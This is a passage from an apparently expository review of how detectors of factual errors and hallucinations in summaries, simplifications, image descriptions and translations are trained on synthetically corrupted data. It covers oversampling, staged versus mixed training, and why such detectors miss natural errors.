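The program produced far more insertions at level 1 than at level 2, so Devaraj and colleagues kept only a random sample of the level 1 pairs. The level 0 pairs come from the annotated training set, so fine-tuning uses them again.

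Training had three rounds:

| Round | Training data | Epochs | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pretraining | 80% of the synthetic set | 10 | 0.0001 |
| Fine-tuning | 80% of the annotated set | 50 | 0.0001 |
| Final pass | The whole annotated set | 1 | 0.00003 |

An epoch is one pass through the data, and the learning rate controls how much the model changes at each step. In the first two rounds, Devaraj and colleagues compared checkpoints on the remaining 20% and kept the one with the highest average F1 for levels 1 and 2. In the final pass, they also trained the model on the annotated pairs they had held back. They skipped the first round for the deletion classifier.

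### Repeating rare examples

In every round, Devaraj and colleagues oversampled the rarer levels by repeating their examples until each level was as common as the largest one. Matching the 810 annotated substitution pairs at level 0 means using each of the 110 level 1 pairs about seven times per epoch and each of the 33 level 2 pairs about 25 times. Over 50 epochs, the model trains on each severe substitution in its training split about 1,200 times.

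Without oversampling, the model could reach a low training loss while ignoring level 2. But repeating an example adds no new information, and a model with over 100 million weights can easily memorise 33 sentence pairs. If one of them were about Dr Okafor's trial, the model could learn that the name "Okafor" signals a severe substitution. That rule would be correct each of the 25 times the pair appeared in an epoch, but useless on any other text. Synthetic pretraining reduces this risk in the first round, which has 2,008 different level 2 pairs, each appearing only about twice per epoch.

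The shortage also affects the choice of checkpoint. A fifth of 33 is six or seven pairs, so recognising one more severe substitution raises the measured recall for level 2 by about 15 percentage points. With batches of 64 pairs and a test every ten steps, 50 epochs produce about 150 scores to choose from, and the highest is probably due partly to luck.

Oversampling also makes severe errors as common as faithful pairs in the training data, so the detector is likely to flag too many faithful pairs as errors, as with FactCC's evenly split training data.

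### Results on annotated test pairs

Devaraj and colleagues tested the classifiers on the human-written simplifications and model outputs that they had annotated for their study of errors. The table gives the F1 for each level, as a percentage:

| Classifier | Synthetic pretraining | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Yes | 87.9 | 36.6 | 30.4 |
| Substitution | Yes | 82.7 | 19.8 | 9.5 |
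| Deletion | No | 84.2 | 57.1 | 52.1 |

Without the synthetic data, F1 for insertion and substitution was near zero on level 1, level 2 or both. Pretraining raised these scores, but the classifiers were still weak. F1 for severe (level 2) substitutions was only 9.5. If precision and recall were equal, the detector would find about one in ten of these errors, and about nine in ten of its level 2 alarms would be wrong.

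The deletion classifier did best without any synthetic errors, probably because it had far more annotated ones. The gap between insertion and substitution is harder to explain, since their annotated sets contain almost the same number of errors and the substitution classifier had nearly three times as many synthetic ones. The substitution labels may explain the gap, because annotators agreed less about substitutions and the synthetic level 2 pairs often keep the main idea. Severe substitutions may also be rarer in the test set, which by itself lowers F1.

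Devaraj and colleagues did not test the corruptions separately, so we don't know how much each one contributes. Negations could have helped while refilled words did harm, or the reverse. Measuring each contribution would have required repeating all three rounds with one kind of corruption left out at a time.

Alternatively, the extra training may have helped regardless of what the examples contained. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) tested this in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* with a BERT model that assigns patents to 64 categories. Trained on only 165 real patents, the model had an F1 of 0.120. Adding patent-like texts written by language models raised F1 to 0.702. Repeating the 165 real patents to reach the same number of examples raised it to 0.678, so almost all of the improvement came from training on more examples, even repeated ones.

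This explanation fits the simplification classifiers less well. The patent model started from at most ten epochs of 165 examples in batches of 16, or about 110 updates, whereas fine-tuning on the oversampled substitution set takes about 1,500. If Devaraj and colleagues used the same schedule without synthetic data, their classifiers failed even after training on the annotated errors many times.

### Pretraining on refilled phrases about images

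Whitehead, Phillips and Hendryx (2024) tested synthetic pretraining in more detail, using detectors that compare a text with an image instead of a source text. In *Pre-Training Multimodal Hallucination Detectors with Corrupted Grounding Data*, they trained models to mark the words in an image description that do not match the image.

Whitehead and colleagues started with about 122,000 machine-written answers to questions about images. Another program had already linked phrases in these answers, such as "a set of bottles", to the parts of the image they describe. The researchers hid these linked phrases, called grounded phrases, and had T5, a language model that could not see the image, fill the gaps. They stopped T5 from reusing the original words, except very common ones, and sampled the replacements for variety. They put 75% to 100% of the new phrases into the answer and labelled them as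 errors. In one example, "a set of bottles" became "saucers".

The detectors were versions of LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Whitehead and colleagues fine-tuned them on 500, 1,000 or 10,000 descriptions in which people had marked the errors. A predicted passage counted as correct only if it had the right label and overlapped sufficiently with the marked one. For the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6, the F1 scores were:

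| Training | 500 annotated | 1,000 annotated | 10,000 annotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated data only | 17.98 | 18.64 | 31.52 |
| Synthetic data first, then annotated | 25.30 | 23.35 | 31.52 |
| Synthetic and annotated data mixed | 11.75 | 13.25 | 19.07 |

Pretraining on synthetic errors raised F1 by 7.3 points for the detector trained on 500 annotated descriptions, which then scored higher than the one trained on 1,000 without pretraining. With 10,000 descriptions, pretraining made no difference. The pretrained detector scored lower with 1,000 descriptions than with 500, so differences of about two points may be noise. Whitehead and colleagues also relied on another 979 annotated descriptions to validate all of these detectors.

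The improvement depended on where the program put the errors. Refilling random stretches of text instead of grounded phrases lowered the scores at every amount of annotated data, and with 10,000 descriptions, this kind of pretraining was worse than none. This is probably because many random stretches contain nothing that the image could confirm or contradict. In the constructed sentence, it would be like refilling "said the" instead of "340 patients". The errors also had to be plausible when there were few annotated descriptions, since filling the grounded gaps with one to five random words then lowered the scores.

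Pretraining helped even though about a third of the phrases labeled as errors were not the intended kind. Whitehead and colleagues checked 50 examples by hand and found that 66% of the new phrases were real errors, 10% meant the same as the original, 18% were vaguer but not clearly wrong, and 6% were nonsense or had other faults.

### Why the order may matter

Mixing the same synthetic data with the annotated descriptions gave worse results than using no synthetic data. One possible explanation is that the synthetic examples outnumber the annotated ones. If Whitehead and colleagues used their full synthetic set, 500 annotated descriptions made up 0.4% of the mixture, and 10,000 made up less than 8%. Most updates would then fit the model to the synthetic labels until training ends. When the annotated data come last, the final updates all come from real errors.

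Researchers had noticed this effect earlier in grammar correction, where programs also plant mistakes in correct sentences. Kiyono, Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Incorporating Pseudo Data into Grammatical Error Correction*, compared the two orders using about 561,000 human-corrected sentence pairs. Their score was F0.5, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall. When a trained model produced the mistakes, the results were:

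| Training | 1.4 million synthetic pairs | 14 million synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic first, then human-corrected | 41.1 | 44.5 |
| Mixed | 40.4 | 40.3 |

Using ten times as many synthetic pairs improved the model only when it trained on them before the human-corrected pairs. Kiyono and colleagues suggest that in the larger mixture the synthetic pairs outweigh the human-corrected ones, which make up about 4% of it. With the smaller synthetic set, the order mattered less, and mixing could even work better. When a program made the mistakes by randomly masking, deleting and inserting words, mixing scored 41.0. Pretraining on the synthetic pairs scored 38.5, slightly below the 38.8 of a model trained without them.

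*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) compares mixed and sequential training mathematically for a much simpler model, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. The real and synthetic examples have the same kind of inputs, but their labels come from different weights. Let δ be the difference between the two sets of weights and p the synthetic share of the data. As both kinds of data grow with p fixed, the extra error from mixed training approaches a constant proportional to p²‖δ‖², where the norm gives more importance to inputs that vary more. If the model trains on the synthetic data first and the real data second, the extra error approaches zero, also as the data grow.

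A made-up example with a single weight shows why. Suppose that the correct weight is 10, the synthetic data favour 8 and the untrained model starts at 0. If 90% of a mixture is synthetic, training settles at the compromise 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2. More data of both kinds will not move it, so it stays 1.8 away from the correct value. Now suppose that the model trains on the synthetic data first and reaches 8, and that each later step on real data closes a tenth of the remaining gap:

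| Training | Gap after 10 real steps | Gap after 50 real steps |
|---|---|---|
| Real data only, starting from 0 | 3.49 | 0.05 |
| Synthetic data first, starting from 8 | 0.70 | 0.01 |

The synthetic data only determine where the training on real data begins. Pretraining helps here because it starts the model at 8, which is closer to the target of 10 than the untrained model's 0. If the synthetic data favoured 25, the model would start further from the target than an untrained one, and pretraining would do harm. Li and Zou prove that pretraining reduces the expected error if and only if its starting point leaves less error after the real-data steps than the original starting point does. That error includes random variation from the finite synthetic sample.

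The theory treats a neural network as a weighted sum and assumes that real and synthetic texts differ only in their labels, when they also differ in their wording. It also cannot fully account for the experiments with images. It predicts that the influence of a bad start fades as real data accumulate, but pretraining on randomly placed refills still did harm with 10,000 annotated descriptions.

### Recent comparisons of staged and mixed training

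The most systematic recent comparison is in image classification. In *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data*, Wachter, Niehaus and Schöning (2025) tested three kinds of neural network on three datasets with nine proportions of synthetic images. They kept the total number of images constant for each dataset and repeated every combination ten times. Training on synthetic images first was better than mixing them with real ones in 635 of 810 comparisons (78%), and its advantage generally grew with the synthetic share. With 90% synthetic images, one network was about twice as accurate when trained on them first as when trained on the mixture. The main exception was a convolutional network that learned to classify photographs with the help of hand-drawn sketches, for which mixing was consistently better.

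*Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection* (2025) reports a similar pattern for locating objects in images. It compares the two approaches across four ways of making synthetic images and three amounts of real data. Training on synthetic images first did better in ten of the twelve combinations. With images made by cutting and pasting objects, its lead shrank from 20.8 points with 2.5% of the real data to 5.2 points with 10%.

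Another option is to pretrain on synthetic errors and then keep some of them in the fine-tuning data. Pechman, Straka and colleagues (2025) tried this for Czech grammar correction in *Refining Czech GEC*, partly because an earlier Czech system had used two synthetic sentences for every annotated one during fine-tuning. On one test set, F0.5 fell from 81.19 with no synthetic sentences in the fine-tuning data to 80.98 with two per annotated sentence and 80.24 with five. There was the same small decline on a second test set. Kiyono and colleagues had also found no improvement when they added 250,000 synthetic pairs to fine-tuning.

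Yousefiramandi and Cooney found the opposite in their work on patents. Shuffling synthetic and real texts together worked better than three other arrangements, including five epochs of synthetic text followed by five of real patents. That sequence may have done worse partly because its second phase was so short. Five epochs on 165 patents is only about 55 updates, and they also halved the learning rate for that phase. In the simple example with one weight, stopping so early would leave the model close to where the synthetic data had put it. The synthetic texts may also have had more reliable labels than planted errors, because language models wrote them to fit given categories.

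These results favour training on synthetic errors first when they greatly outnumber the annotated errors and many of the synthetic labels are doubtful. Both conditions hold for the simplification detectors. The synthetic substitution set contains 6,580 errors, and the annotated set contains 143. If the two sets were mixed, more than 98% of the level 2 substitutions would be sentences with refilled words, and the detector would learn the meaning of "severe" almost entirely from them. However, Devaraj and colleagues did not try mixing, so there is no direct evidence for their task.

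### How the benefit changes with more annotated data

Li and Zou's analysis implies that the benefit of pretraining should shrink as annotated data accumulate, because the starting point matters less and less. Whitehead and colleagues' results for all four of their models broadly agree. The table shows the change in F1 from pretraining:

| Model | 500 annotated | 1,000 annotated | 10,000 annotated |
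|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, 13 billion parameters | +7.32 | +4.71 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | +3.87 | +4.93 | +0.96 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion parameters | +2.71 | +3.16 | +0.78 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | +3.45 | +6.80 | +0.83 |

The gain of seven points comes from a single model. The average gain is 4.3 points with 500 descriptions, 4.9 with 1,000 and 0.6 with 10,000. Most of the decline therefore happens between 1,000 and 10,000 descriptions, but there are no measurements in between.

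The benefit of synthetic text falls more steeply in the patent experiments. It added 0.582 to F1 with 165 real patents but only 0.007 with the full set of 9,566. Much of the first gain comes from the extra volume, which matters less when there are already thousands of real examples.

Synthetic examples also become less useful as their number grows. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) compares texts generated by language models with human-labelled ones for training classifiers in several languages. Up to about 100 training examples, the two kinds gave similar results. Beyond that, adding human-labelled texts kept improving the classifier, while the benefit of adding synthetic ones levelled off. The generated texts may have been too alike, since the researchers did nothing to make them diverse.

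Pretraining can still help a detector that is already good. Lehmann and Werthebach (2026), in *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction*, trained models to find names, dates and other personal details in German medical records. Pretraining on synthetic records raised F1 from 0.850 to 0.873, although training on synthetic records alone was worse than training on real ones. The synthetic records' labels were more reliable than labels from corruptions, because a language model wrote each record with placeholders and a program then inserted the personal details and noted their exact positions.

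In text simplification, Devaraj and colleagues tested only one amount of annotated data, about 1,000 pairs, and did not pretrain the deletion classifier. It is therefore unknown whether synthetic errors would still help with a few hundred annotated errors per level.

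## How well the trained detectors find real errors

The classifiers that Devaraj and colleagues trained scored poorly on annotated simplifications. They may have failed to learn the synthetic errors, or they may have learned them well and still missed the natural ones. Studies that test the same detector on both kinds of error support the second explanation. These detectors find nearly all the synthetic errors but far fewer natural ones, and on some texts they do little better than guessing.

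Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sort test sets by where the errors come from. Natural test sets contain errors that models made while doing their usual task. Semi-natural ones also contain a model's own errors, but researchers set up the conditions to provoke them. In PsiloQA, for example, models had to answer questions without the text they needed. In synthetic test sets such as HADES, a program or language model created the errors directly. They treat a score as describing a detector on a particular test set, and they warn that good results on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones.

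### Synthetic errors and model errors compared

Before testing any detectors, Goyal and Durrett compared the errors themselves. They sorted them by hand into four groups:

| Group | What is wrong | Constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A name, number or date | "The trial had enrolled 430 patients by March." |
| Event | Who did what, or what happened | "Dr Okafor had enrolled in the trial by March." |
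| Noun phrase | Another description | "The cancer trial had enrolled 340 patients by March." |
| Other | Grammar, repetition or garbled text | "The trial had trial had enrolled 340." |

Goyal and Durrett also marked errors in the first three groups as intrinsic or extrinsic. They applied the scheme to 100 BART summaries of BBC articles, 50 CNN/DailyMail summaries from ten models, and two kinds of synthetic data. The first kind came from FactCC's edits. For the second, they had a paraphrasing model reword correct summaries and took its tenth-best version of each, which is more likely than the best one to contain an error.

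The models made different kinds of errors on the two news datasets. On BBC articles, 60% of BART's errors were extrinsic. On CNN/DailyMail, most errors were intrinsic event errors, which arose when a model shortened a sentence or merged two. In one summary, two boys from Delaware were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were actually in hospital after a trip there.

FactCC's edits rarely produce such errors. They mostly change names and numbers, and almost all the intrinsic event errors they create come from pronoun swaps. Suppose the constructed article also reports that a second hospital will join the trial in May. A model might merge the two facts and write "The trial had enrolled 340 patients at a second hospital by March", an error that no swap or negation of a single sentence would produce.

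The exact shares are uncertain because the samples are small and the two researchers did the sorting themselves. On 50 summaries that both checked, they agreed 74% of the time on what counted as an error. When both marked the same words, they chose the same category 84% of the time.

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, collected a larger sample. Three crowd workers judged each sentence of 2,250 model summaries, 1,250 for CNN/DailyMail and 1,000 for the BBC articles. Their agreement on whether a sentence was faithful was moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.58), but on a small sample their majority vote matched an expert's judgement closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.86). They found at least one error in 92% of the BBC summaries and 43% of the CNN/DailyMail ones. The commonest errors were:

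| Dataset | Commonest types |
|---|---|
| BBC | Information from outside the article; wrong entity |
| CNN/DailyMail | Wrong entity; wrong or unclear reference, such as a pronoun |

The BBC result agrees with Goyal and Durrett's. The CNN/DailyMail result looks different, partly because Pagnoni and colleagues define error types differently from Goyal and Durrett. For example, Pagnoni and colleagues classify swapping a verb's subject and object as an entity error, while Goyal and Durrett classify it as an event error.

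The error rate also depends on the summarisation model. On CNN/DailyMail it ranged from 74% for an early neural model to 23% for BERTSum. The improvement came mainly from fewer errors within single statements. Wrong references and false links between statements made up a larger share of the errors in BERTSum's and BART's summaries. FactCC checks one summary sentence at a time, so it cannot detect many of these.

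### Scores on synthetic and natural errors

Goyal and Durrett then trained three detectors on each kind of synthetic data. For each news dataset, they used about 50,000 examples from FactCC's edits or 40,000 from the paraphrasing model. All three detectors start from ELECTRA, an encoder about the size of BERT's smaller version. The first, like FactCC, gives the whole summary one label.

The second, called DAE, checks each grammatical link between words separately and rejects the summary if any link lacks support in the source. In the constructed sentence, one link connects "trial" to "enrolled" and another connects "340" to "patients". If the output has 430 instead of 340, the source still supports the first link but not the second.

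The third detector, DAE-Weak, makes the same judgements but learns only from labels for whole summaries. Every link in a faithful summary must hold, while an unfaithful summary must have at least one failed link among those that do not occur in the source. For unfaithful summaries, training raises the predicted probability that at least one of these links fails, 1 − ∏pₐ, where pₐ is the predicted probability that link a holds.

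The table compares the detectors' scores on held-out synthetic examples with their balanced accuracy on human-labelled summaries. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| Training errors | Detector | CNN/DailyMail, synthetic | CNN/DailyMail, natural | BBC, synthetic | BBC, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC's edits | Whole summary | 96.4% | 72.3% | 96.1% | 50.9% |
| FactCC's edits | DAE | 95.4% | 76.7% | 94.3% | 51.2% |
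| FactCC's edits | DAE-Weak | 94.8% | 75.2% | 95.3% | 53.6% |
| Paraphrases | Whole summary | 91.2% | 64.4% | 97.9% | 54.2% |
| Paraphrases | DAE | 97.3% | 72.1% | 97.1% | 53.0% |
| Paraphrases | DAE-Weak | 97.8% | 71.1% | 95.9% | 51.6% |

On CNN/DailyMail, the detectors lose about 19 to 27 points when they move from synthetic to natural errors, but they have still learned something useful. The best, DAE trained on FactCC's edits, scores slightly above FactCC's 74.1% on the same sentences. On the BBC summaries, all six do about as well as guessing.

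The small differences among the BBC scores may be noise. Judging by the error rates in other studies of these summaries, only about 50 of the 500 in the test are faithful, so each faithful summary counts for about one percentage point of the score.

Even 76.7% would mean many false alarms. On the CNN/DailyMail test set, a detector that classified 76.7% of each class correctly would catch about 48 of the 62 unfaithful sentences but also flag about 103 of the 441 faithful ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

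A detector that scores higher on synthetic errors is not necessarily better at finding real ones. On CNN/DailyMail, DAE-Weak with paraphrases had the highest synthetic score but ranked fifth of the six on natural errors. During training, scores on unseen synthetic examples rose steadily and stayed high, while scores on human-labelled summaries went up and down from one checkpoint to the next. Goyal and Durrett therefore chose the CNN/DailyMail checkpoints using the human-labelled sentences that Kryściński and colleagues had used for the same purpose. Without human labels, a developer could easily have stopped training at a poor checkpoint and been unable to tell.

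### Training on human labels instead

The BBC summaries had defeated every detector trained on synthetic errors, so Goyal and Durrett trained the same three on 2,000 of the summaries that Maynez and colleagues' annotators had marked. They counted a summary as unfaithful if it contained any marked word. On the same 500 test summaries, the results were:

| Detector | Best result with synthetic errors | 2,000 human-labelled summaries |
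|---|---|---|
| Whole summary | 54.2% | 65.6% |
| DAE-Weak | 53.6% | 70.9% |
| DAE | 53.0% | 78.7% |

A few thousand human labels were far more useful here than 40,000 or 50,000 synthetic ones. Much of the gain depended on the detail of the labels, since DAE was trained on which words were wrong and the whole-summary detector was not. But detail alone was not enough, because DAE still scored close to 50% when trained on synthetic data that also marked which links were wrong.

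Although their detector scored 78.7% and still made many mistakes, Goyal and Durrett used it to mark unsupported words in the journalists' summaries. They then trained BART without rewarding it for reproducing those words. When seven people judged new summaries of 50 articles, the average share of "factual" verdicts rose from 37.4% to 46.5%.

Training on human-labelled BBC summaries did not help detectors on CNN/DailyMail. The best of them reached only 55.9% there, while DAE trained on FactCC's synthetic edits reached 76.7%. When no labelled examples of the target kind of text were available, synthetic errors made from that text were therefore a much better choice than human labels from elsewhere.

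Human labels did transfer between summarisation models trained on the same BBC data. In a separate experiment, Goyal and Durrett trained DAE on summaries from all but one model and tested it on the summaries from the model they left out. Its scores ranged from 74.1% to 85.3%, about the same as when they added 200 of that model's summaries to the training data. However, the test was easier than it sounds because the dataset has five summaries for each of 500 articles, so the 2,000 training summaries covered every article in the test.

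### Which kinds of error the detectors catch

An overall score can hide large differences between error types. In *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization*, Zhu, Qi and Lau (2023) trained a BERT classifier, BERTMulti, to identify the type of error in summaries of chats and meetings. They made 80,000 synthetic examples of each type by corrupting sentences from human-written summaries. They replaced names, pronouns and verbs with others of the same kind, and reversed causal links by changing words such as "because" to "so". Half of the replacement names and verbs came from the same conversation, which produced intrinsic errors, and half came from other conversations, which produced extrinsic errors.

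BERTMulti labelled 98.24% of the synthetic validation examples correctly. Zhu and colleagues then tested it on 1,340 sentences from summaries by six models. Two annotators had labelled each sentence and settled their disagreements in a meeting with one of the researchers. On these sentences, BERTMulti's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for all classes, was only 0.24. An F1 of 0.72 for sentences without errors raised that average, which was 0.15 for the five classes of error alone.

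Zhu and colleagues compared BERTMulti with DAE and with QAFactEval, a question-based detector like FEQA. Neither DAE nor QAFactEval classifies errors by type, so the researchers added rules to infer the type from the grammar of the suspect words. The last column of this table is calculated from the number of errors of each type.

| Error | BERTMulti | DAE | QAFactEval | Flagging every sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
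| Wrong subject, object or attribute | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.45 | about 0.32 |
| Wrong time, place or other circumstance | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.23 | about 0.07 |
| Wrong verb | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | about 0.15 |
| Wrong or unclear reference | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.11 | about 0.09 |
| False link between statements, or other | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.00 | about 0.12 |

Wrong references are the only error type on which BERTMulti clearly beats a program that flags every sentence, and it is also the best of the three detectors on this type. Training on pronoun swaps may therefore help a detector find natural pronoun errors. On verb errors, BERTMulti does worse than flagging every sentence, even though it was trained on tens of thousands of replaced verbs. Almost no detector found the false links, so Zhu and colleagues merged them with the "other" class.

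Synthetic training looks no worse than the alternatives in these results. DAE and QAFactEval had macro F1 scores of 0.24 and 0.25, and the best combination of several detectors reached 0.26. Zhu and colleagues advise against using their detectors in real applications without further improvement.

For *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023) paid crowd workers to make a small edit to human-written CNN/DailyMail summaries so that each contained one new error. The instructions specified the type of error for 693 summaries and let workers choose it for another 196. The workers made these errors on request, so they are not natural errors, but they lack the regularities of a program's edits.

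The researchers used two measures. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the detector gives the edited summary a lower score than its original. AUC measures ranking across the whole set, so it also compares summaries of different articles. For both measures, guessing gives 50%. FactCC's results on the errors of a specified type were:

| Error | Consistency | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Entity, intrinsic | 61.7% | 62.9% |
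| Entity, extrinsic | 59.1% | 57.0% |
| Circumstance, intrinsic | 63.4% | 61.9% |
| Circumstance, extrinsic | 59.0% | 58.8% |
| Verb, intrinsic | 49.1% | 50.1% |
| Verb, extrinsic | 60.5% | 50.8% |
| Wrong reference | 65.3% | 58.0% |
| All | 59.5% | 57.2% |

The pattern fits FactCC's training. FactCC's AUC is highest for intrinsic errors in entities and circumstances, which the swaps in its training data imitate. It does no better than guessing on wrong verbs, because the program that generates the training data negates verbs but never replaces them. Its consistency is highest for wrong references, which resemble the pronoun swaps.

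When the workers chose their own errors, FactCC's consistency was 48.0% and its AUC 51.5%. Its consistency was the lowest of the twelve metrics on both sets of errors, even below ROUGE and BLEU, which measure word overlap. Text length may be part of the problem, since FactCC was trained on single sentences and Ma and colleagues seem to have scored whole summaries.

Their errors are also harder to detect than those models make. Most of the metrics had AUCs of 50% to 70% on these pairs, but 70% to 84% on a comparable set of model-written summaries. In one pair, thieves enter a building through its "communal" lift shaft, and the worker changed the word to "private". To spot the error, a reader has to infer that a lift used by several businesses isn't private. The results therefore probably understate how well FactCC finds errors in model-written news summaries.

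### Tests on simplified text

FactCC did better against its competitors when Vendeville and colleagues tested six existing tools on their annotated simplifications, which contain natural errors. FactCC had been trained only on news. The first column of scores gives the AUC for detecting any error. The other two give the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over different levels of recall. On this measure, a random ranking would score about the share of examples that contain the error.

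| Tool | Any error (AUC) | Information errors | Simplification errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| FEQA | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| QAGS | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| FactAcc | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| LENS | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| BERTScore | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Random ranking | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

FactCC is best at detecting errors of any type and at detecting information errors, which include contradictions of the source and changes of topic. LENS, which was trained on human ratings of simplifications, does slightly better than FactCC only on simplification errors, which include lost content, unneeded additions and concepts made too general or too specific.

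FactCC has the highest reported AUC, 0.68, but BERTScore would score 0.77 if its ranking were reversed. BERTScore's reported AUC is 0.23, and a value that far below 0.5 means that a tool separates the classes but ranks them the wrong way round. The calculation may have treated high similarity as a sign of error, even though low similarity should indicate errors.

FactCC also beat a random ranking by the most on the more obvious faults. It scored 0.15 on changes of topic, compared with 0.06 for a random ranking, and 0.12 against 0.04 on leftover prompts and other unrequested material. It scored only 0.17 against 0.14 on statements that contradict the source, which FactCC's negations and swaps are supposed to imitate, and 0.21 against 0.20 on lost content. The annotators hardly agreed on information errors, so no detector could match those labels very closely.

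Other methods also struggle with this kind of text. Marturi and Elwazzan (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches*, entered a shared task that used the same error categories. They fine-tuned encoders to recognise the categories, asked the large language model Llama 3.3 to do the same, and trained a small network to combine the model's answers with those of a DeBERTa classifier. Their F1 scores were:

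| Method | No error | Information errors | Simplification errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.515 | 0.167 | 0.129 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.694 | 0.114 | 0.128 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.680 | 0.269 | 0.306 |
| DeBERTa and Llama combined | 0.763 | 0.301 | 0.374 |

Synthetic training alone probably doesn't explain the weak results on simplified text, since both fine-tuned encoders scored below 0.17 on each of the two kinds of error, and a model several hundred times their size did only moderately well. These scores are not directly comparable with FactCC's, which use a different measure.

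### The dispute over machine translation

Machine translation researchers have objected to artificial tests as well as synthetic training data. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) point out that translation systems seldom produce text unrelated to the source, so earlier studies made such failures more common by disturbing the training data or the input, or by testing systems on unfamiliar subjects. No one had shown that the methods that worked in those studies also worked under ordinary conditions.

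To test them, the researchers trained a German-English system on clean data and had it translate about 1.3 million other sentences. They ran each detection method over the results, took 250 of the translations it rated worst and sampled another 250 from its lowest-rated 0.4%. After removing overlaps, they had 3,415 translations, which professional translators labelled:

| Label | Translations | Share |
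|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,048 | 60% |
| Ordinary translation error | 1,073 | 31% |
| Hallucination | 294 | 9% |

Most of the translations the methods flagged as suspicious were fine. One earlier rule flagged any translation that shared almost no character sequences with a human translation. It had worked when systems translated unfamiliar material, but here it flagged only two of the 1.3 million sentences.

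Guerreiro and colleagues tested the detector that Zhou and colleagues had trained on text rewritten by BART, scoring each translation by the share of words the detector flagged. The best method that needed no human translation used the translation system's own confidence, (1/L) Σ log P(yₖ), where L is the number of word pieces and P(yₖ) is the probability the system gave to piece k when it generated the translation. This method needs no synthetic errors and no trained detector.

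However, they count a translation as a hallucination only if it is detached from the source or repeats phrases uncontrollably. In one example, a complaint about the price of bus tickets in Stockholm became a description of a hotel there. They treat wrong names and dates as ordinary errors, so an output with 430 patients instead of 340 would not count as a hallucination. Their result is evidence against using detectors trained on synthetic errors to find these severe failures, but it does not show how well such detectors find the small errors that most corruptions imitate.

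In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) tried synthetic training again for Sinhala-to-English translation. They knew of the objection but had no labelled errors for this language pair. Their program swapped names, changed numbers, replaced words with antonyms and exchanged subjects with objects. It also used a translation model to reword English sentences with high randomness. A multilingual encoder trained on the resulting examples had an F1 of 0.841 for detecting wrong words in unseen synthetic examples.

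Since all the corruptions edit the English text alone, the detector could have learned to spot odd English and ignore the Sinhala. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke checked this by changing the source and keeping the labels. The scores are AUCs for whole sentences:

| Condition | AUC |
|---|---|
| Correct source | 0.970 |
| Source from another sentence | 0.540 |
| No source | 0.507 |
| Detector retrained without any sources | 0.850 |

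The detector clearly uses the source. It flagged 4.5% of faithful translations when they were paired with their own source, and all of them when paired with a different one. But a detector retrained without any Sinhala still reached 0.850, so the corrupted English alone contains many clues.

On these synthetic errors, the trained detector had an AUC of 0.972, compared with 0.880 for a translation model's confidence in the same comparison. Guerreiro and colleagues had found that confidence worked better on natural hallucinations. The two studies also differ in language, detector and definition of an error, so the source of the errors may not be the only reason for the opposite results. Still, a developer who had tested the two methods only on synthetic errors would have had good reason to choose the trained detector.

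Obeysekara and Jayatilleke also ran their detector on 1,485 sentences translated by each of eight systems. It flagged between 51 and 433 translations per system, or 3% to 29%. Nobody has labelled these translations, so the number of real errors among them is unknown. The detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of faithful human translations, so all 51 flags for the lowest-scoring system could be false alarms. The researchers found that the detector often flagged harmless synonyms, such as "stated" for "said", which their labelling procedure had marked as errors in the training data.

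## Why detectors trained on synthetic errors miss real ones

A detector can score above 90% on synthetic errors and far lower on natural ones for several reasons, each with a different remedy. The corruptions may leave out whole kinds of error, or some of their labels may be wrong. The synthetic examples may contain clues that natural errors lack. Errors may also be much rarer when the detector is used than they were in training.

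An experiment on software bugs separates the effect of rarity from the rest. Labelled bugs are scarce too, so researchers plant them in correct code. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, trained a detector to find places where a programmer had used the wrong variable. Half of the training programs contained a planted bug. They then ran three tests:

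| Test set | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted bugs in half of the programs | Nearly perfect |
| Real bugs in half of the programs | Precision 7 points lower, recall 56 points lower |
| Real bugs among a realistic number of correct programs | Precision of 3% |

When the detector was tested on real bugs instead of planted ones, the main effect was that it missed more of them. Adding correct programs to the test, without changing the bugs, produced so many false alarms that they far outnumbered the true ones. Poor coverage, wrong labels and misleading clues could all have contributed to the missed bugs, and separating these causes requires other tests.

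### Errors that no rule produces

A detector trained only on swaps and negations has no training examples of two facts wrongly merged, as in the constructed output that put the 340 patients at a second hospital. It may still flag such an error if it has learned to compare texts in general, but it can reach a low training loss without learning to do so.

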